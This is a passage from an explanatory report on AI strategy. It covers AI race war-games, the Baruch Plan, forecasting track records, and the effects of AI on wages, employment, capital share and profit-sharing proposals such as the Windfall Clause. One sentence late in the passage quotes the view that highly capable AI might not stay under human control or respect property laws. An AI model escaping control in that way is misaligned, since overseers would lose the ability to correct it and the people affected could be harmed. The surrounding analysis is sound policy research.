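- The side that was losing often attacked to stop the leader from deploying its most advanced system.
- A few games produced an agreement to slow down or develop the technology jointly. Usually at least one team secretly broke it.
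- No team ever delayed deployment of the most advanced AI because of immediate safety concerns, although facilitators offered this choice in almost every game.

The games that went well usually involved cooperation between states, and often a pause before the most advanced AI arrived. The facilitators became more worried that fear of a rival's AI could start a war. They also came to think that states with opposed political systems would often need to guarantee each other's independence before either deployed AI that advanced. The facilitators live in Britain and the United States and describe themselves as committed to Western values, but they grew more willing to accept a Chinese victory in the AI race if Western states could keep their autonomy.

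These lessons are more useful as a list of things that could happen than as evidence of how often they would. Gruetzemacher and colleagues designed the game so that companies would race ahead unless governments acted early, so it isn't surprising that governments often fell behind. Three facilitators helped create the game, ran it, judged the results of players' actions and wrote the paper. They filled in a standard record for only 17 of the 43 games. The players came mostly from Britain, the United States and other parts of Europe, and many already worked on AI risk or were training to.

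The players' politics may have affected the results too. The facilitators report that games tended to end badly after a Republican replaced a Democrat as president, and that China usually behaved more predictably than the United States. But they say even American players had trouble switching between playing a Democratic president and a Republican one. A few Western players' idea of a Republican president or a Chinese official is poor evidence of what either would do.

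Real companies can also behave differently from the players. OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra over safety concerns, although that model was far less powerful than the systems in the game's final turns. The designers expected large firms such as Alphabet and Microsoft to lead, but much of the most innovative work came from younger companies.

### Learning from the Baruch Plan

Historians can study what leaders actually did under pressure. In *International Control of Powerful Technology* (2021), Waqar Zaidi and Allan Dafoe examine attempts between 1944 and 1951 to bring atomic energy under international control. The best known is the Baruch Plan, which the American financier Bernard Baruch presented to the United Nations in June 1946. Under the plan, an international authority would have controlled dangerous nuclear activities everywhere, from uranium mines to enrichment plants, and the United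 States would eventually have given up its bombs. No country could have vetoed the punishment of violators.

The Soviet Union wanted the United States to destroy its weapons first, and it refused to give up its veto. It had already started work on its own bomb, which it tested in 1949, long after the plan had become deadlocked.

Zaidi and Dafoe draw several lessons for other powerful technologies. When leaders face a technology that threatens everyone's survival, even radical proposals can attract wide support. But that support may be weak or cynical, since a government risks little by backing a plan it expects its rival to reject. Secrecy can make an agreement harder to reach. Scientists may have great influence, but they need political skill to use it. The public can push leaders towards cooperation, but may be badly informed and easy to manipulate. Zaidi and Dafoe also found that officials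 mostly muddled through without a clear grand strategy.

The Baruch Plan of 1946 is good evidence against the claim that governments would never consider giving up control of a decisive technology, because the American government formally proposed doing so. It is much weaker evidence about whether such a proposal could succeed, because nobody can test how a different plan would have fared. Better terms might have made a difference if the dispute over the veto was decisive, but not if Stalin would have rejected any plan that let inspectors into the Soviet Union.

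Researchers also have to decide how closely the past resembles the present. For example, governments built the first atomic bombs, whereas private companies lead in AI. Uranium and the plants that process it are easier to find than copies of software, although advanced chips may be a partial equivalent to uranium. The United States briefly had the only bombs, but several companies now have models of similar ability. People can therefore argue for or against a treaty by choosing which similarities or differences to stress, without getting any facts wrong.

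The choice of historical episode also matters. The wartime race to build the atomic bomb, for instance, fits poorly with the claim that teams are safer when they know less about one another. Emery-Xu and colleagues say the United States put speed before safety partly because it was uncertain about Germany's progress. Albert Einstein, who had urged President Roosevelt to support atomic research, later said he would have done nothing if he had known that Germany would fail. In that case, better information about a rival might have slowed the race.

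### How forecasts have fared

Forecasts have an advantage over the other methods because people can check them when the date arrives. *AI 2027*, a scenario the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, made this easier by attaching dates and numbers to many of its predictions. In early 2026 the project graded the predictions for 2025. On the measures it could quantify, AI had advanced at very roughly 65% of the predicted pace. Most of the other predictions were about on schedule.

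In the scenario, AI becomes superhuman at coding in March 2027, about 23 months after publication. At 65% of the predicted pace, reaching that point would take about 35 months, until around March 2028. That delay would be a large error for anyone planning around 2027, but it is small compared with the gap between this forecast and those that put such systems decades away. The AI Futures Project has since moved its dates both earlier and later.

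There are reasons to be cautious about this grade. The forecasters marked their own work, and the overall figure depends on which measures they counted and how they weighted them. The predictions for 2025 were mostly about ordinary progress in AI products. The scenario's most dramatic claims are about what happens after AI takes over AI research, and a good score for 2025 is little evidence that those claims are right.

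Expert panels, by contrast, have tended to underestimate AI progress. In 2021 the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt organised a contest in which forecasters predicted AI's progress on several tests. They expected the best score on a set of competition mathematics problems to be about 13% in June 2022, but it was about 50%. In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and experts gave an 8.6% chance. AI systems reached that standard in July 2025.

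Gruetzemacher and colleagues made the technology in their game advance faster than their own median forecasts, partly to make players think about rapid progress. By 2024 the game's timetable had proved more accurate than the forecasts.

*AI 2027* erred by being too bold, so the boldest forecast is not always the best. Mathematics tests are also easier for AI developers to train on than most paid work, because answers can be checked quickly and clearly. The tournament's organisers later found no clear link between participants' accuracy on short-term questions and their estimates of extinction risk. Governments therefore can't yet use forecasters' short-term records to decide whose estimates of the largest risks to trust.

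### Evidence for an event with no precedent

*To regulate or not* (2019), another model of an AI race, gave as one reason for using mathematics that there was not yet enough data. Researchers now have several more years of developers' behaviour to study, but still no data on the transition as a whole. They can look for evidence about parts of it, starting by testing the assumptions that people's conclusions depend on.

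Three models lead to different conclusions about whether developers should have to reveal what their unreleased systems can do. The 2013 model gives a reason against disclosure. Emery-Xu and colleagues' model supports it unless small leads decide the race, and Fudenberg and Koh's suggests that hidden capabilities make restraint harder. Part of this disagreement is about how decisive the race is. Researchers could begin to measure that by finding out how long the best system usually keeps its lead, how many customers leave when a rival overtakes it, and how often a developer with fewer chips gets ahead. If leads are short and customers rarely switch, the case for disclosure is stronger, at least for commercial competition. A military race might be much more decisive, and so might one in which AI speeds up AI research.

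A conclusion also deserves more trust if several methods support it. The role-playing games, the history of the bomb and most of the newer models all suggest that secrecy can make rivalry more dangerous. But these sources are not fully independent. Dafoe co-wrote both the Baruch study and *Safety Not Guaranteed*, and Fudenberg and Koh thank him for discussions of their model. Gruetzemacher helped define radically transformative AI and design the game about it. People who share ideas may build them into a model, a game and a reading of history, and then take the agreement as confirmation.

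Results are more informative when researchers didn't want or expect them. Fernández Domingos and Han expected a higher risk to make players more careful, but reported that it didn't. The AI Futures Project published a score that made its own scenario look too fast. Researchers can make such surprises more likely by writing down their predictions in advance and by asking people who disagree with them to design the test. For games like Intelligence Rising, a team in Beijing could write the rules and run the sessions, and researchers could compare its results with those from Britain.

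How much evidence a decision needs also depends on how much harm it would do if it were wrong. A few models and historical cases may be enough to justify a cheap, reversible rule such as incident reporting. A worldwide ban on training more capable models would need a stronger case, since it could delay medical advances and might be hard to lift. Its supporters can't be expected to produce an example of the catastrophe they want to prevent, but both they and people who want development to continue can reasonably be asked which observations would change their minds.

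## What advanced AI could do to employment and wages

Economists can already measure the transition's effects on employment using payroll records, job advertisements and software companies' logs. These data cover only recent AI systems, so to work out what much more capable AI would do to wages, economists also need a theory of how machines replace and assist workers.

### Jobs as bundles of tasks

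Economists who study automation usually treat a job as a bundle of tasks. When machines take over some of the tasks, employers need fewer hours of human work for them, but the tasks left to people can become more valuable.

Suppose a bookkeeper spends 30 hours a week entering transactions and 10 hours advising clients. If software takes over the data entry, she can advise four times as many clients. Her time becomes more valuable if clients want that much more advice. If they don't, her firm needs fewer bookkeepers. Technology can also create new tasks, which is one reason two centuries of automation have not left most people without work.

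This protection doesn't keep wages above the cost of having AI do the same work for long. Suppose AI can do an hour of a translator's work, equally well, for $4 of compute. An employer who pays a translator $30 for that hour will lose business to competitors who use AI. A translator who can do no other work therefore can't earn more than $4 an hour for long, however skilled she is. If the price of compute halves, her maximum wage falls to $2.

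The most that employers will pay a person for work AI can do is higher if the AI needs supervision. If someone paid $40 an hour spends six minutes checking each hour of AI work, the checking raises the cost of that hour from $4 to $8. A chip shortage can also delay the fall in wages, because employers bid up the price of compute until companies build more of it.

### When wages keep rising and when they collapse

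In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, Korinek and Suh (2024) ask what happens as the tasks that only people can do run out. They divide work into very small tasks. Teaching economics, for example, includes recalling theories, preparing slides and noticing when students look lost. They rank these tasks by complexity, which they prefer to measure by the computing power a machine would need to do them. Adding a column of numbers ranks very low, while walking over rough ground ranks much higher, even though people find it easy.

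As technology improves, machines can do tasks further up the ranking. Korinek and Suh assume that the small tasks never change, so a new job is only a new combination of old tasks. Writing prompts for AI systems is a new occupation, but it consists of things people have always done, such as deciding what they want and judging whether they got it. New jobs therefore can't protect workers once machines can do every task.

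Wages can fall well before that point. Let *K* be the amount of capital (machines, buildings and chips), *L* the amount of labour, and Φ the share of tasks that machines can do. Workers earn more than the return on a unit of capital until Φ reaches:

Φ = (*K*/*L*) / (1 + *K*/*L*)

With ten units of capital for each unit of labour, this happens when machines can do 10/11 of all tasks, or about 91%. The tasks that only people can do then no longer need everyone's labour, so some people have to compete with machines. This pulls all wages down to the return on capital, which is the economy-wide equivalent of the $4 limit.

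The table below shows values calculated from Korinek and Suh's formulas for such an economy, holding capital and technology fixed. It assumes an elasticity of substitution of 0.5, which means extra work on one task is a poor replacement for missing work on another. Output and wages both start at 1.

| Share of tasks machines can do | Output | Wage |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 50% | 3.6 | 3.3 |
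| 70% | 7.2 | 4.7 |
| 80% | 9.6 | 3.7 |
| 90% | 11.0 | 1.2 |
| 91% or more | 11.0 | 1.0 |

In the model, wages rise until machines can do about 70% of tasks, then fall by almost four-fifths. Output keeps growing for most of that decline, so workers could get poorer while their country gets richer. Wages don't fall to zero, because a person can still produce as much as a unit of capital can, but they may not be enough to live on.

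In reality people also save and invest. More capital makes labour scarcer again and pushes wages up, so the path of wages depends on how fast automation advances relative to investment. Korinek and Suh simulate four scenarios of how this could unfold.

| Scenario | Tasks | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | Some always stay beyond machines, and machines take over 1% of the remainder each year | Output grows by about 2% a year, and wages keep rising |
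| Baseline AGI | Machines can do everything after 20 years | Wages rise slightly, then collapse before year 20, and growth reaches 18% a year |
| Aggressive AGI | Machines can do everything after 5 years | Wages collapse after about 3 years |
| Bout of automation | Machines quickly take over many tasks, but a long tail remains | Wages collapse, then start to recover around year 9 |

The two AGI scenarios assume that human work has a maximum complexity because the brain's computing power is finite. Once machines can do work of that complexity, wages fall to the return on capital, no matter how much people save.

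The business-as-usual scenario assumes that there is no maximum to how complex tasks can be. Even then, wages keep growing only if there are enough very complex tasks. With the values Korinek and Suh use in their simulations, wages grow in the long run only if machines take over less than 18% of the remaining human tasks each year. At 1%, wages grow by 2% a year. They grow fastest, at 18% a year, when machines take over 9% of the remaining tasks annually. At 15%, they grow by 6% a year, and from 18% upwards they stagnate at the return on capital. The exact figures depend heavily on the chosen values, but the general pattern is that automation helps workers unless too much of it happens too quickly.

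The outlook also depends on other assumptions. If production needs something in fixed supply, such as land or minerals, that supply eventually limits what investment can add. When Korinek and Suh give such a resource a 10% share in production, wages peak after about ten years even in the business-as-usual scenario. If AI also speeds up invention, however, the return on capital rises, and wages can recover with it. If machines replace the least skilled people first, a shrinking group of the most skilled workers could earn more and more while everyone else's pay falls to the return on capital.

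### Why Acemoglu expects a small effect

The MIT economist Daron Acemoglu also starts from tasks but predicts a far smaller effect. In *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, he estimated that AI would raise total factor productivity by at most 0.66% over ten years, down from 0.71% in an early draft. Total factor productivity is how much an economy produces from given amounts of labour and capital. MIT's *What do we know about the economics of AI?* reports his estimate that AI would raise GDP by 1.1% to 1.6% over the decade.

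His method is to multiply the share of tasks that AI affects by the average cost saving on those tasks. According to MIT Sloan, the university's business school, he estimates that AI will be able to do only about 5% of tasks profitably within ten years. An average saving of about 13% on those tasks would give his result:

5% × 13% ≈ 0.65%

In the AGI scenarios, the share of tasks that AI affects reaches 100%, but this difference explains only part of the gap in predicted growth. If AI affected 50% of tasks and still saved 13% on each, productivity would rise by 6.5% in ten years, or less than 1% a year. Korinek and Suh get growth of 18% a year because they also assume that machines can replace people completely and that the economy can keep building more machines. Acemoglu's multiplication works for modest changes in costs but would be unreliable for a change that large.

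The two papers also address different questions. Acemoglu uses early studies of how much AI helps with particular tasks to forecast one decade. Korinek and Suh work out what would follow from several assumptions about AI, without estimating how likely each is. In *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024), Korinek says the outcome depends on how complex human work is and how fast AI improves. Someone who expects AGI in 2050 could accept Acemoglu's forecast for the next ten years and still worry about wages after that.

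Small productivity gains don't necessarily help workers. If AI does a $30 task for $29, the worker loses the task but the employer saves only $1, which creates little new demand for labour elsewhere. Acemoglu says nobody knows yet where new tasks for humans will come from.

### Young workers in exposed occupations

The most detailed recent evidence comes from ADP, an American payroll company. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) follow 3.5 to 5 million employees a month at a fixed set of firms. They sort occupations into five groups by how much of the work AI language models could help with, and measure how employment changed between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026.

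They find no sign of widespread job losses. Employment in the whole sample grew by about 6%, and in the most exposed group by about 4%. But among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups and grew by about 10% in the other three:

0.89 / 1.10 ≈ 0.81

Employment of young people in exposed occupations was about 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the rest. The same calculation with data to July 2025 gave 15%. Older workers show no comparable gap.

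The gap opened because firms hired fewer young people; dismissals and resignations did not rise. It is concentrated in occupations where people mostly use AI to do tasks for them. Employment has held steady or grown in occupations where they mostly use it as an aid. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that AI may be better at replacing knowledge from books than knowledge from experience, which would put beginners at a disadvantage.

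Base pay has hardly changed. In Korinek and Suh's model, wages fall until everyone has work, but these employers seem to have kept pay steady and hired fewer people. If that pattern continues, a fall in the value of labour could reduce vacancies long before it reduces average wages. But the data exclude bonuses and shares, so some changes in pay may be missing.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues stress that they have not shown that AI caused the gap, and they report several reasons for doubt:

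- Employment of young workers fell by 18% in the most exposed group relative to the least exposed. Adjusting for the share of graduates in each occupation reduces this to 9%. Something else may have hurt educated workers, or AI may be hurting them because it is good at what universities teach.
- Exposed occupations boomed early in the pandemic. About 13 percentage points of their relative decline since mid-2020 only reversed that boom, though another 17 points took them below their earlier level.
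- A national survey shows a much smaller gap between the most and least exposed groups. From 2022 to 2024 it was about 2 percentage points in the survey and 13 in the ADP data. The two sources agree closely for professional, information and financial services.

In the second quarter of 2026, 5.6% of recent American graduates were unemployed and 42% were underemployed, meaning they worked in jobs that don't usually need a degree, according to Federal Reserve Bank of New York data cited in *The Capability Transfer* (2026). These rates don't show whether AI is responsible. SIEPR, an economic policy institute at Stanford, points to several studies that found negative effects on the hiring of young workers in AI-exposed jobs in the United States and Britain, beginning in 2022.

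The Economic Policy Institute, a Washington think tank, doubts that AI is causing the weak job market. Its *Class of 2026* points out that unemployment also rose among young people without degrees, who are less likely to work in exposed occupations. This is a reason to look for causes that affect all young people, such as a general slowdown in hiring. But it doesn't rule out an additional effect of AI, because Brynjolfsson and colleagues also find a gap in occupations that employ few graduates.

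### Remote work as a rival explanation

Lambert and Schindler (2026) argue in *The Broken Ladder* that economists have been too quick to blame AI. Many of the jobs that AI could affect can also be done from home, and remote work spread shortly before ChatGPT appeared. Economists who look only at AI may therefore attribute the effects of remote work to AI.

Lambert and Schindler analyze 243 million new hires and 407 million job advertisements from the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia between 2017 and 2025. They find that the link between AI exposure and falling junior hiring becomes much weaker once they account for remote work. A plausible reason is that beginners are harder to train when their colleagues are at home. According to OPB's *Many recent grads say AI is making it harder to get a job* (2026), a New York Fed analysis also found that companies are less likely to hire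 recent graduates for jobs that people can do remotely.

The timing supports them too. In Forked Lightning's *Remote work containerized the office, paving the way for AI*, the Harvard economist David Deming notes that the relative decline in junior hiring began in early 2022, months before ChatGPT. AI chatbots can't have caused a decline that started before companies had them, though they could have made it worse later.

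Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested the remote-work explanation on the ADP data. Adjusting for remote work reduced the relative fall in young workers' employment only from 18% to 15%. They also found a gap in exposed jobs that people can't easily do from home, such as bank teller and receptionist. When they followed Lambert and Schindler's method as closely as they could, AI exposure still predicted a decline in the share of new hires who were young. They think the results may differ because Lambert and Schindler used different data, drawn from online professional profiles and job advertisements.

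Deming suggests that the two causes may be connected. In his account, remote work led companies to separate routine office tasks from the rest of a junior job and handle them through computers, which made it easier to give those tasks to AI. If he is right, researchers may never be able to fully separate their effects using statistics.

AI has probably contributed to the gap, given that the gap kept widening into 2026 and is largest where people use AI to replace their own work. How much AI has contributed is still unknown. It would be useful to test whether the gap keeps growing where the amount of remote work has stopped changing.

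### More code, but not much more software

Programmers adopted AI early, so their work shows what can happen when machines become very good at one task in a job. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a software company whose chief technology officer announced in June 2025 that its engineers should double their output within a year. The company measured output in pull requests, packages of code changes that a programmer submits for approval.

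The study covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. Because the developers started using AI at different times, He and colleagues could compare each person's output before and after adoption, and account for general trends using coworkers whose AI use hadn't changed. Output rose by about 12% when a developer started using AI and kept rising with practice. The company approached its target in the tenth month.

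Checking the code became the bottleneck. The number of pull requests per reviewer doubled, and within months of the announcement automated tools were reviewing more of the changes than people were. Human reviewers increasingly approved code without comment. The code did not get noticeably worse by the company's measures, since developers didn't have to undo or repair changes more often. The researchers consider the company an unusually favourable case because it gave staff unlimited access to AI tools. Its developers also chose when to start using AI and how much to use it, so the exact size of the effect is uncertain.

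*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) examines whether AI coding tools also increase the amount of software that people use. The study covers more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code, and compares AI users with similar developers who didn't use it. Tools that complete lines of code raised the number of code changes by 40%. Adding interactive agents brought the total increase to 140%, and adding autonomous agents brought it to 180%. But MIT Sloan reports that the same developers started only 50% more projects and published only 30% more releases. More apps appeared in the app stores, but overall app use did not increase.

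Demirer and colleagues explain this by the human work that remains, such as deciding what to build and testing it. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI and human effort, which means that AI is a poor replacement for the missing human part. To see what this implies, suppose both kinds of effort have equal weight in production. If AI's contribution doubles and people's stays the same, output is multiplied by:

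(½ × 2⁻³ + ½)^(−1/3) ≈ 1.21

Doubling AI's effort raises output by 21%, and even unlimited AI effort would raise it by only 26%.

Bottlenecks like this help explain why large gains on single tasks have had modest effects on the economy, as Acemoglu would expect. They also protect the wages of people who do the remaining work, but only while machines can't do it. At the company He and colleagues studied, automated reviewers were already taking over part of the reviewing that had become the bottleneck. An elasticity estimated while the work still requires people can't predict what will happen after machines can do it.

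This evidence is not yet enough to distinguish between Korinek and Suh's scenarios. Steady employment and wages fit both the business-as-usual scenario and the early years of the baseline AGI scenario, in which wages rise before they collapse. More informative signs would be a hiring gap that spreads to experienced workers, falling pay for new recruits, or companies that stop using human reviewers without any loss of quality.

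### If labour stops being scarce

Labour economists have long studied how workers find new jobs after losing their old ones to new technology or a factory closure. They usually assume that most people will eventually find work that someone needs them to do. Researchers in AI strategy also consider what would happen if that assumption stopped being true.

Advanced AI could weaken workers' bargaining power. A strike works because it is expensive for the employer. If AI can do the strikers' work for $4 an hour, a strike costs little and may encourage the employer to replace them permanently. Workers would then lose influence over safety, working hours and what their company does, as well as pay. Redistribution could replace lost wages but would not by itself restore that influence, and a government that no longer depended on people's work might have less reason to listen to them.

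Political stability depends partly on how quickly wages fall. In the aggressive AGI scenario, wages collapse after about three years, which is shorter than many governments' terms of office. Even if wages eventually recover, as in the bout-of-automation scenario, voters would first go through several years of very low pay, and a government that took power in that period might not give it up when wages rose again. A country in such a crisis could also be less willing to make international agreements about AI, as Dafoe's agenda suggests.

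The choice of policy depends on which scenario is coming. Retraining can help if people still have scarce tasks to move into, but it can't keep wages up once machines can do every task. Society could then reserve some jobs for people. Korinek and Suh give priests, judges and lawmakers as examples, and find that enough such jobs would keep wages growing. They add that this may be hard to sustain if AI judges become demonstrably fairer than human ones.

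A government could also slow automation down. Korinek and Suh calculate that to maximise wage growth in the baseline AGI scenario, a government should wait until year 14 and then hold automation back. The country gives up little output at first, but eventually it gives up almost all of the output that full automation would have made possible. The model contains only one economy, so it leaves out rival countries that might automate fully and use the extra wealth to gain military or commercial power. The longer a government kept the policy, the more it would need either an agreement with those rivals or voters willing to give up more and more output.

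## Who would own the wealth that advanced AI creates

Someone whose wage has collapsed can still live well if she owns enough shares, land or machines. But most people own little and live on what they earn, so the more work machines do, the more inequality depends on who owns the machines. Economists divide national income into the labour share, which goes to workers, and the capital share, which goes to owners. In rich countries the capital share has historically been between 20% and 40%, according to Trammell and Patel's *Capital in the 22nd Century*, an essay that set off much of the recent debate.

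### When more capital raises the capital share

Owners don't always gain as a group when they accumulate more capital. A carpenter with two hands has little use for a third hammer. If hammers become plentiful, the rent on each one may fall so far that hammer owners earn less in total. The outcome depends on the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour, σ, which measures how easily employers can replace one with the other. If σ stays constant:

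capital income / labour income = (α / (1 − α)) × (*K*/*L*)^((σ − 1)/σ)

α is the initial capital share, and *K*/*L* is capital per worker as a multiple of its starting level. If the capital share starts at 40%, the ratio of owners' income to workers' income is initially 0.67. If capital per worker then rises a hundredfold, the ratio rises tenfold to 6.7 when σ is 2 (an exponent of ½) and falls to 0.0067 when σ is 0.5 (an exponent of −1).

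| σ | Capital share after the hundredfold rise |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | Under 1% |
| 0.8 | 17% |
| 1 | 40% |
| 1.25 | 63% |
| 2 | 87% |

Most evidence from the past puts σ below 1. Trammell and Patel cite a review of 2,419 estimates from 77 studies that found capital is not an easy substitute for labour in the American economy. Among countries with the latest technology, capital's share of income tends to be smaller in those with more capital per worker.

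The main dissenter is the French economist Thomas Piketty, who argued that σ is above 1, because the amount of capital and the capital share had fallen and risen together in Britain and France. Rognlie (2016) instead traced the recent rise in the capital share to more expensive housing and scarcer land, which let landlords collect more rent without any machine replacing a worker.

Wear and tear matters too, because owners must set aside money to replace old machines. The Institute of Economic Affairs' *Piketty and the inequality puzzle* could cite no study that found σ above 1 after subtracting this cost. But Equitable Growth's *Thomas Piketty, depreciation and the elasticity of substitution* describes a working paper suggesting that the depreciation objection is weaker than it seemed.

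These estimates, like the elasticity for AI coding tools, come from work that still needed people, so they are weak evidence about AI that doesn't need people. In Korinek and Suh's example, workers' share of output falls from 38% when machines can do 80% of tasks to 9% when they can do 91%, even though tasks are poor substitutes for one another.

### Why inequality might keep growing

Piketty argued in a 2013 book that the fortunes of the rich tend to grow faster than everyone else's until war, heavy taxes or wasteful heirs reduce them. Philip Trammell, an economist, and Dwarkesh Patel, a podcaster, think he was wrong about the past because capital could not easily replace labour (σ was below 1), so as the rich accumulated more capital, their returns fell and other people's wages rose. But they expect Piketty to be right once AI and robots can replace labour throughout the economy.

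People own capital unevenly today. The Gini coefficient measures inequality on a scale from 0, if everyone has the same amount, to 1, if one person has everything. In the United States it is 0.42 for income before redistribution and 0.75 for wealth. If all income came from capital and everyone held the same mix of assets, the figure for income would rise to about 0.75.

The real figure would probably be higher. The poorer half of Americans hold about half of their wealth in property, mostly their own homes, and automation does little to make homes more productive. They own only 1% of publicly traded shares, while the richest 1% of households own 54%. Trammell and Patel think income inequality could settle at a Gini coefficient of, say, 0.95. The highest on record is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014.

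After that, inequality will keep growing only if the rich save a larger share of their income than others or earn higher returns. Historically they have done both. If capital earns 20% a year, and one family reinvests 80% of its income while another reinvests 60%, their fortunes grow by 16% and 12% a year, and the ratio between them doubles about every 20 years. Nothing in a fully automated economy would push down the richer family's returns as its fortune grew.

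The rich can earn more partly because they can invest in private companies, whose share of American corporate capital has risen from 8% in 2000 to 19%. According to Kahawatungu's *Anthropic S-1 IPO Filing* (2026), investors valued Anthropic at $965 billion in May 2026. The company applied to sell shares to the public five months later, in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026).

Anthropic's accounts show how much early investors gained on paper as its valuation rose. *Anthropic's S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue* (Nolan, 2026) reports a net loss of $80.7 billion for the first half of the year, but $72.4 billion of this was a non-cash charge, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO filing shows revenue surge, massive losses*. The charge reflects the increased value of notes and other claims that investors could convert into shares.

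New company founders currently displace some old fortunes. If AI systems founded the new companies instead, whoever already owned those systems would get the new fortunes too. Families could also use trusts to stop heirs from spending their inheritance. Trammell and Patel conclude that a global, progressive tax on capital would be essentially the only way to keep inequality from becoming extreme.

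### Scarcity, taxes and competition

In *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* (2026), the economist Brian Albrecht accepts that AI may raise the capital share but doubts that the share will approach 100%. At σ = 2, capital per worker would have to rise about 22,000-fold to take the share from 40% to 99%. Investors will add that much only if each new machine is still profitable. If AI hardware loses 30% of its value each year and savers want a 3% return, a machine has to earn 33% a year, however many machines there already are. Albrecht thinks accumulation could stop with the capital share at 70% or 80%.

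That would rule out the most extreme forecast, but workers would still receive only a fifth to a third of national income. A shrinking group of families could also own most of the capital.

Other scarce resources might limit what machine owners receive. Owners of natural resources now receive about 5% of world income, and their share could rise if robots multiplied until land or energy ran short. But the extra income would go to the owners of land and energy, which wouldn't help most workers.

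Scarce human services would help them more. Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* considers "human-intrinsic" goods, possibly including live music, which people value because a person provides them. If the owners of capital spent 30% of their income on such services, the labour share could stay near 30% even if machines could do everything else. Nobody knows how much they would spend. In *What remains scarce after AGI* (2026), a conversation with Alex Imas and Philip Trammell, one speaker complains that economists have no data on how consumer demand would respond.

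Albrecht's other objection is that workers would end up paying the tax on capital. Suppose savers insist on 4% a year after tax and the government takes half of all capital income. Investments must earn 8% before tax, so companies drop projects that would have earned between 4% and 8%. Workers then have fewer machines to work with and earn less. An international agreement would stop investors from moving their money abroad, but they could still choose to save less.

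This objection is strongest during the transition, when wages are still most people's main income. It weakens as wages shrink, because there is less wage income for the tax to reduce and more capital income to redistribute. Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *Dos Capital* that even a small tax could support everyone in such a rich economy, if a government could still collect it.

Mowshowitz also quotes Tom Holden's case for taxing consumption instead, which would leave investment untaxed. Trammell and Patel reply that the rich might delay their spending until a future government lowered the tax. A consumption tax would also leave ownership concentrated, along with the political influence that comes with it.

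Competition might spread the gains without any tax. Most of the growth that railways made possible went to people who bought and sold goods carried by train, not to the railways' owners. Rival AI companies could likewise cut their prices until customers got most of the benefit. The investor Garry Tan, whom Mowshowitz quotes, argues that open markets would do more for people than redistribution. But low prices don't help someone who has no wage or capital.

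The technology writer Ben Thompson, also quoted by Mowshowitz, finds the whole scenario implausible because AI this capable might not stay under human control or respect today's property laws. Trammell and Patel's argument applies only if AI does both.

### Where the money goes when a few countries supply AI

Suppose an American bank pays a call centre in Manila $100 for work that AI can do for $20. If the bank switches to AI, the Philippines loses $100 of export income, much of it wages. The bank saves $80, which competition may force it to pass on to customers. The other $20 goes to the AI supplier.

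Anthropic's accounts give an idea of what happens to that $20. US rules require the annual accounts in a share prospectus to be audited, but not the interim ones, so the 2026 figures are best treated as unaudited. The half-year and annual figures come from Financial Express, and the second-quarter figures from Kahawatungu.

| Period | Revenue | Operating profit or loss | Audit |
|---|---|---|---|
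| 2023 | $41 million | −$551 million | Required |
| 2024 | $386 million | −$2.98 billion | Required |
| 2025 | $4.59 billion | −$8.06 billion | Required |
| January–June 2026 | $16.29 billion | −$693 million | Not required |
| April–June 2026 only | $11.56 billion | +$974 million | Not required |

In the first half of 2026, Anthropic spent $8.9 billion on compute and infrastructure, or 55% of its revenue. At that rate, $11 of the $20 would go to suppliers of computing power. Kahawatungu totals the company's named compute contracts at about $637 billion, while Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, puts its commitments at roughly $800 billion. Both figures are commentators' unaudited totals for future spending. Most of the named suppliers are American, including Google, Amazon and Microsoft.

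The American government can also tax the profits of companies based in the United States and the salaries they pay. Shareholders may live anywhere, but people in poor countries own few shares. The Philippines would still gain from cheaper AI in its hospitals and businesses, and it could tax sales of AI services. Whether those gains outweighed the lost exports would depend on how much of the country's income had come from work that AI can do.

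For the past 75 years, the poorest countries have on average grown faster than the richest, because imported machines and know-how made their underused labour more productive. Trammell and Patel expect this catching up to slow or stop when machines can produce without that labour. Countries' incomes per person would then stay roughly in proportion to the capital they started with. Oil-rich states could still attract data centres, but most poor countries earn too little from natural resources to make up for this, and foreigners own about half of South Africa's natural resources.

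Competition between AI suppliers would reduce the income that flows to AI-producing countries. The Tribune's *Anthropics IPO filing reveals 1,300% revenue growth, USD 132.9 billion accumulated deficit* (2026) reports Anthropic's warning that customers may switch to cheaper or open-source models. Lower prices would help countries that buy AI, but workers there would have to compete with cheaper AI.

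*Democratising AI* (2023) gives another reason to share the profits widely, which is that generative AI is trained on material people have produced over centuries. Those people lived all over the world, so the argument supports sharing the profits beyond the countries where AI companies pay tax.

### The Windfall Clause

O’Keefe, Cihon and colleagues (2020), in *The Windfall Clause*, propose that AI companies sign a binding promise to donate part of any extraordinarily large profits. They should sign before anyone knows which company will succeed. The amount depends on profits before tax as a percentage of world output. For a company whose profits equal 2% of world output, the illustrative schedule works like this:

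| Slice of profits (% of world output) | Rate | Donation (% of world output) |
|---|---|---|
| First 0.1 | 0% | 0 |
| 0.1 to 1 | 1% | 0.009 |
| 1 to 2 | 20% | 0.2 |
| Total | | 0.209 |

A company with profits equal to 2% of world output would give away about 10% of those profits. The top rate of 50% would apply only to profits above 10% of world output. If world output were $120 trillion, roughly today's level, the company would earn $2.4 trillion and donate about $250 billion a year. That is about $30 for each person alive, or $250 for each of the poorest billion.

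No company has come close to such profits. At its second-quarter rate, Anthropic would make $3.9 billion in operating profit a year, and a company would owe nothing under the schedule until its profits passed $120 billion. But Anthropic estimates that knowledge workers produced over $40 trillion of value in 2025, according to The Tribune. A profit of $2.4 trillion would be 6% of that.

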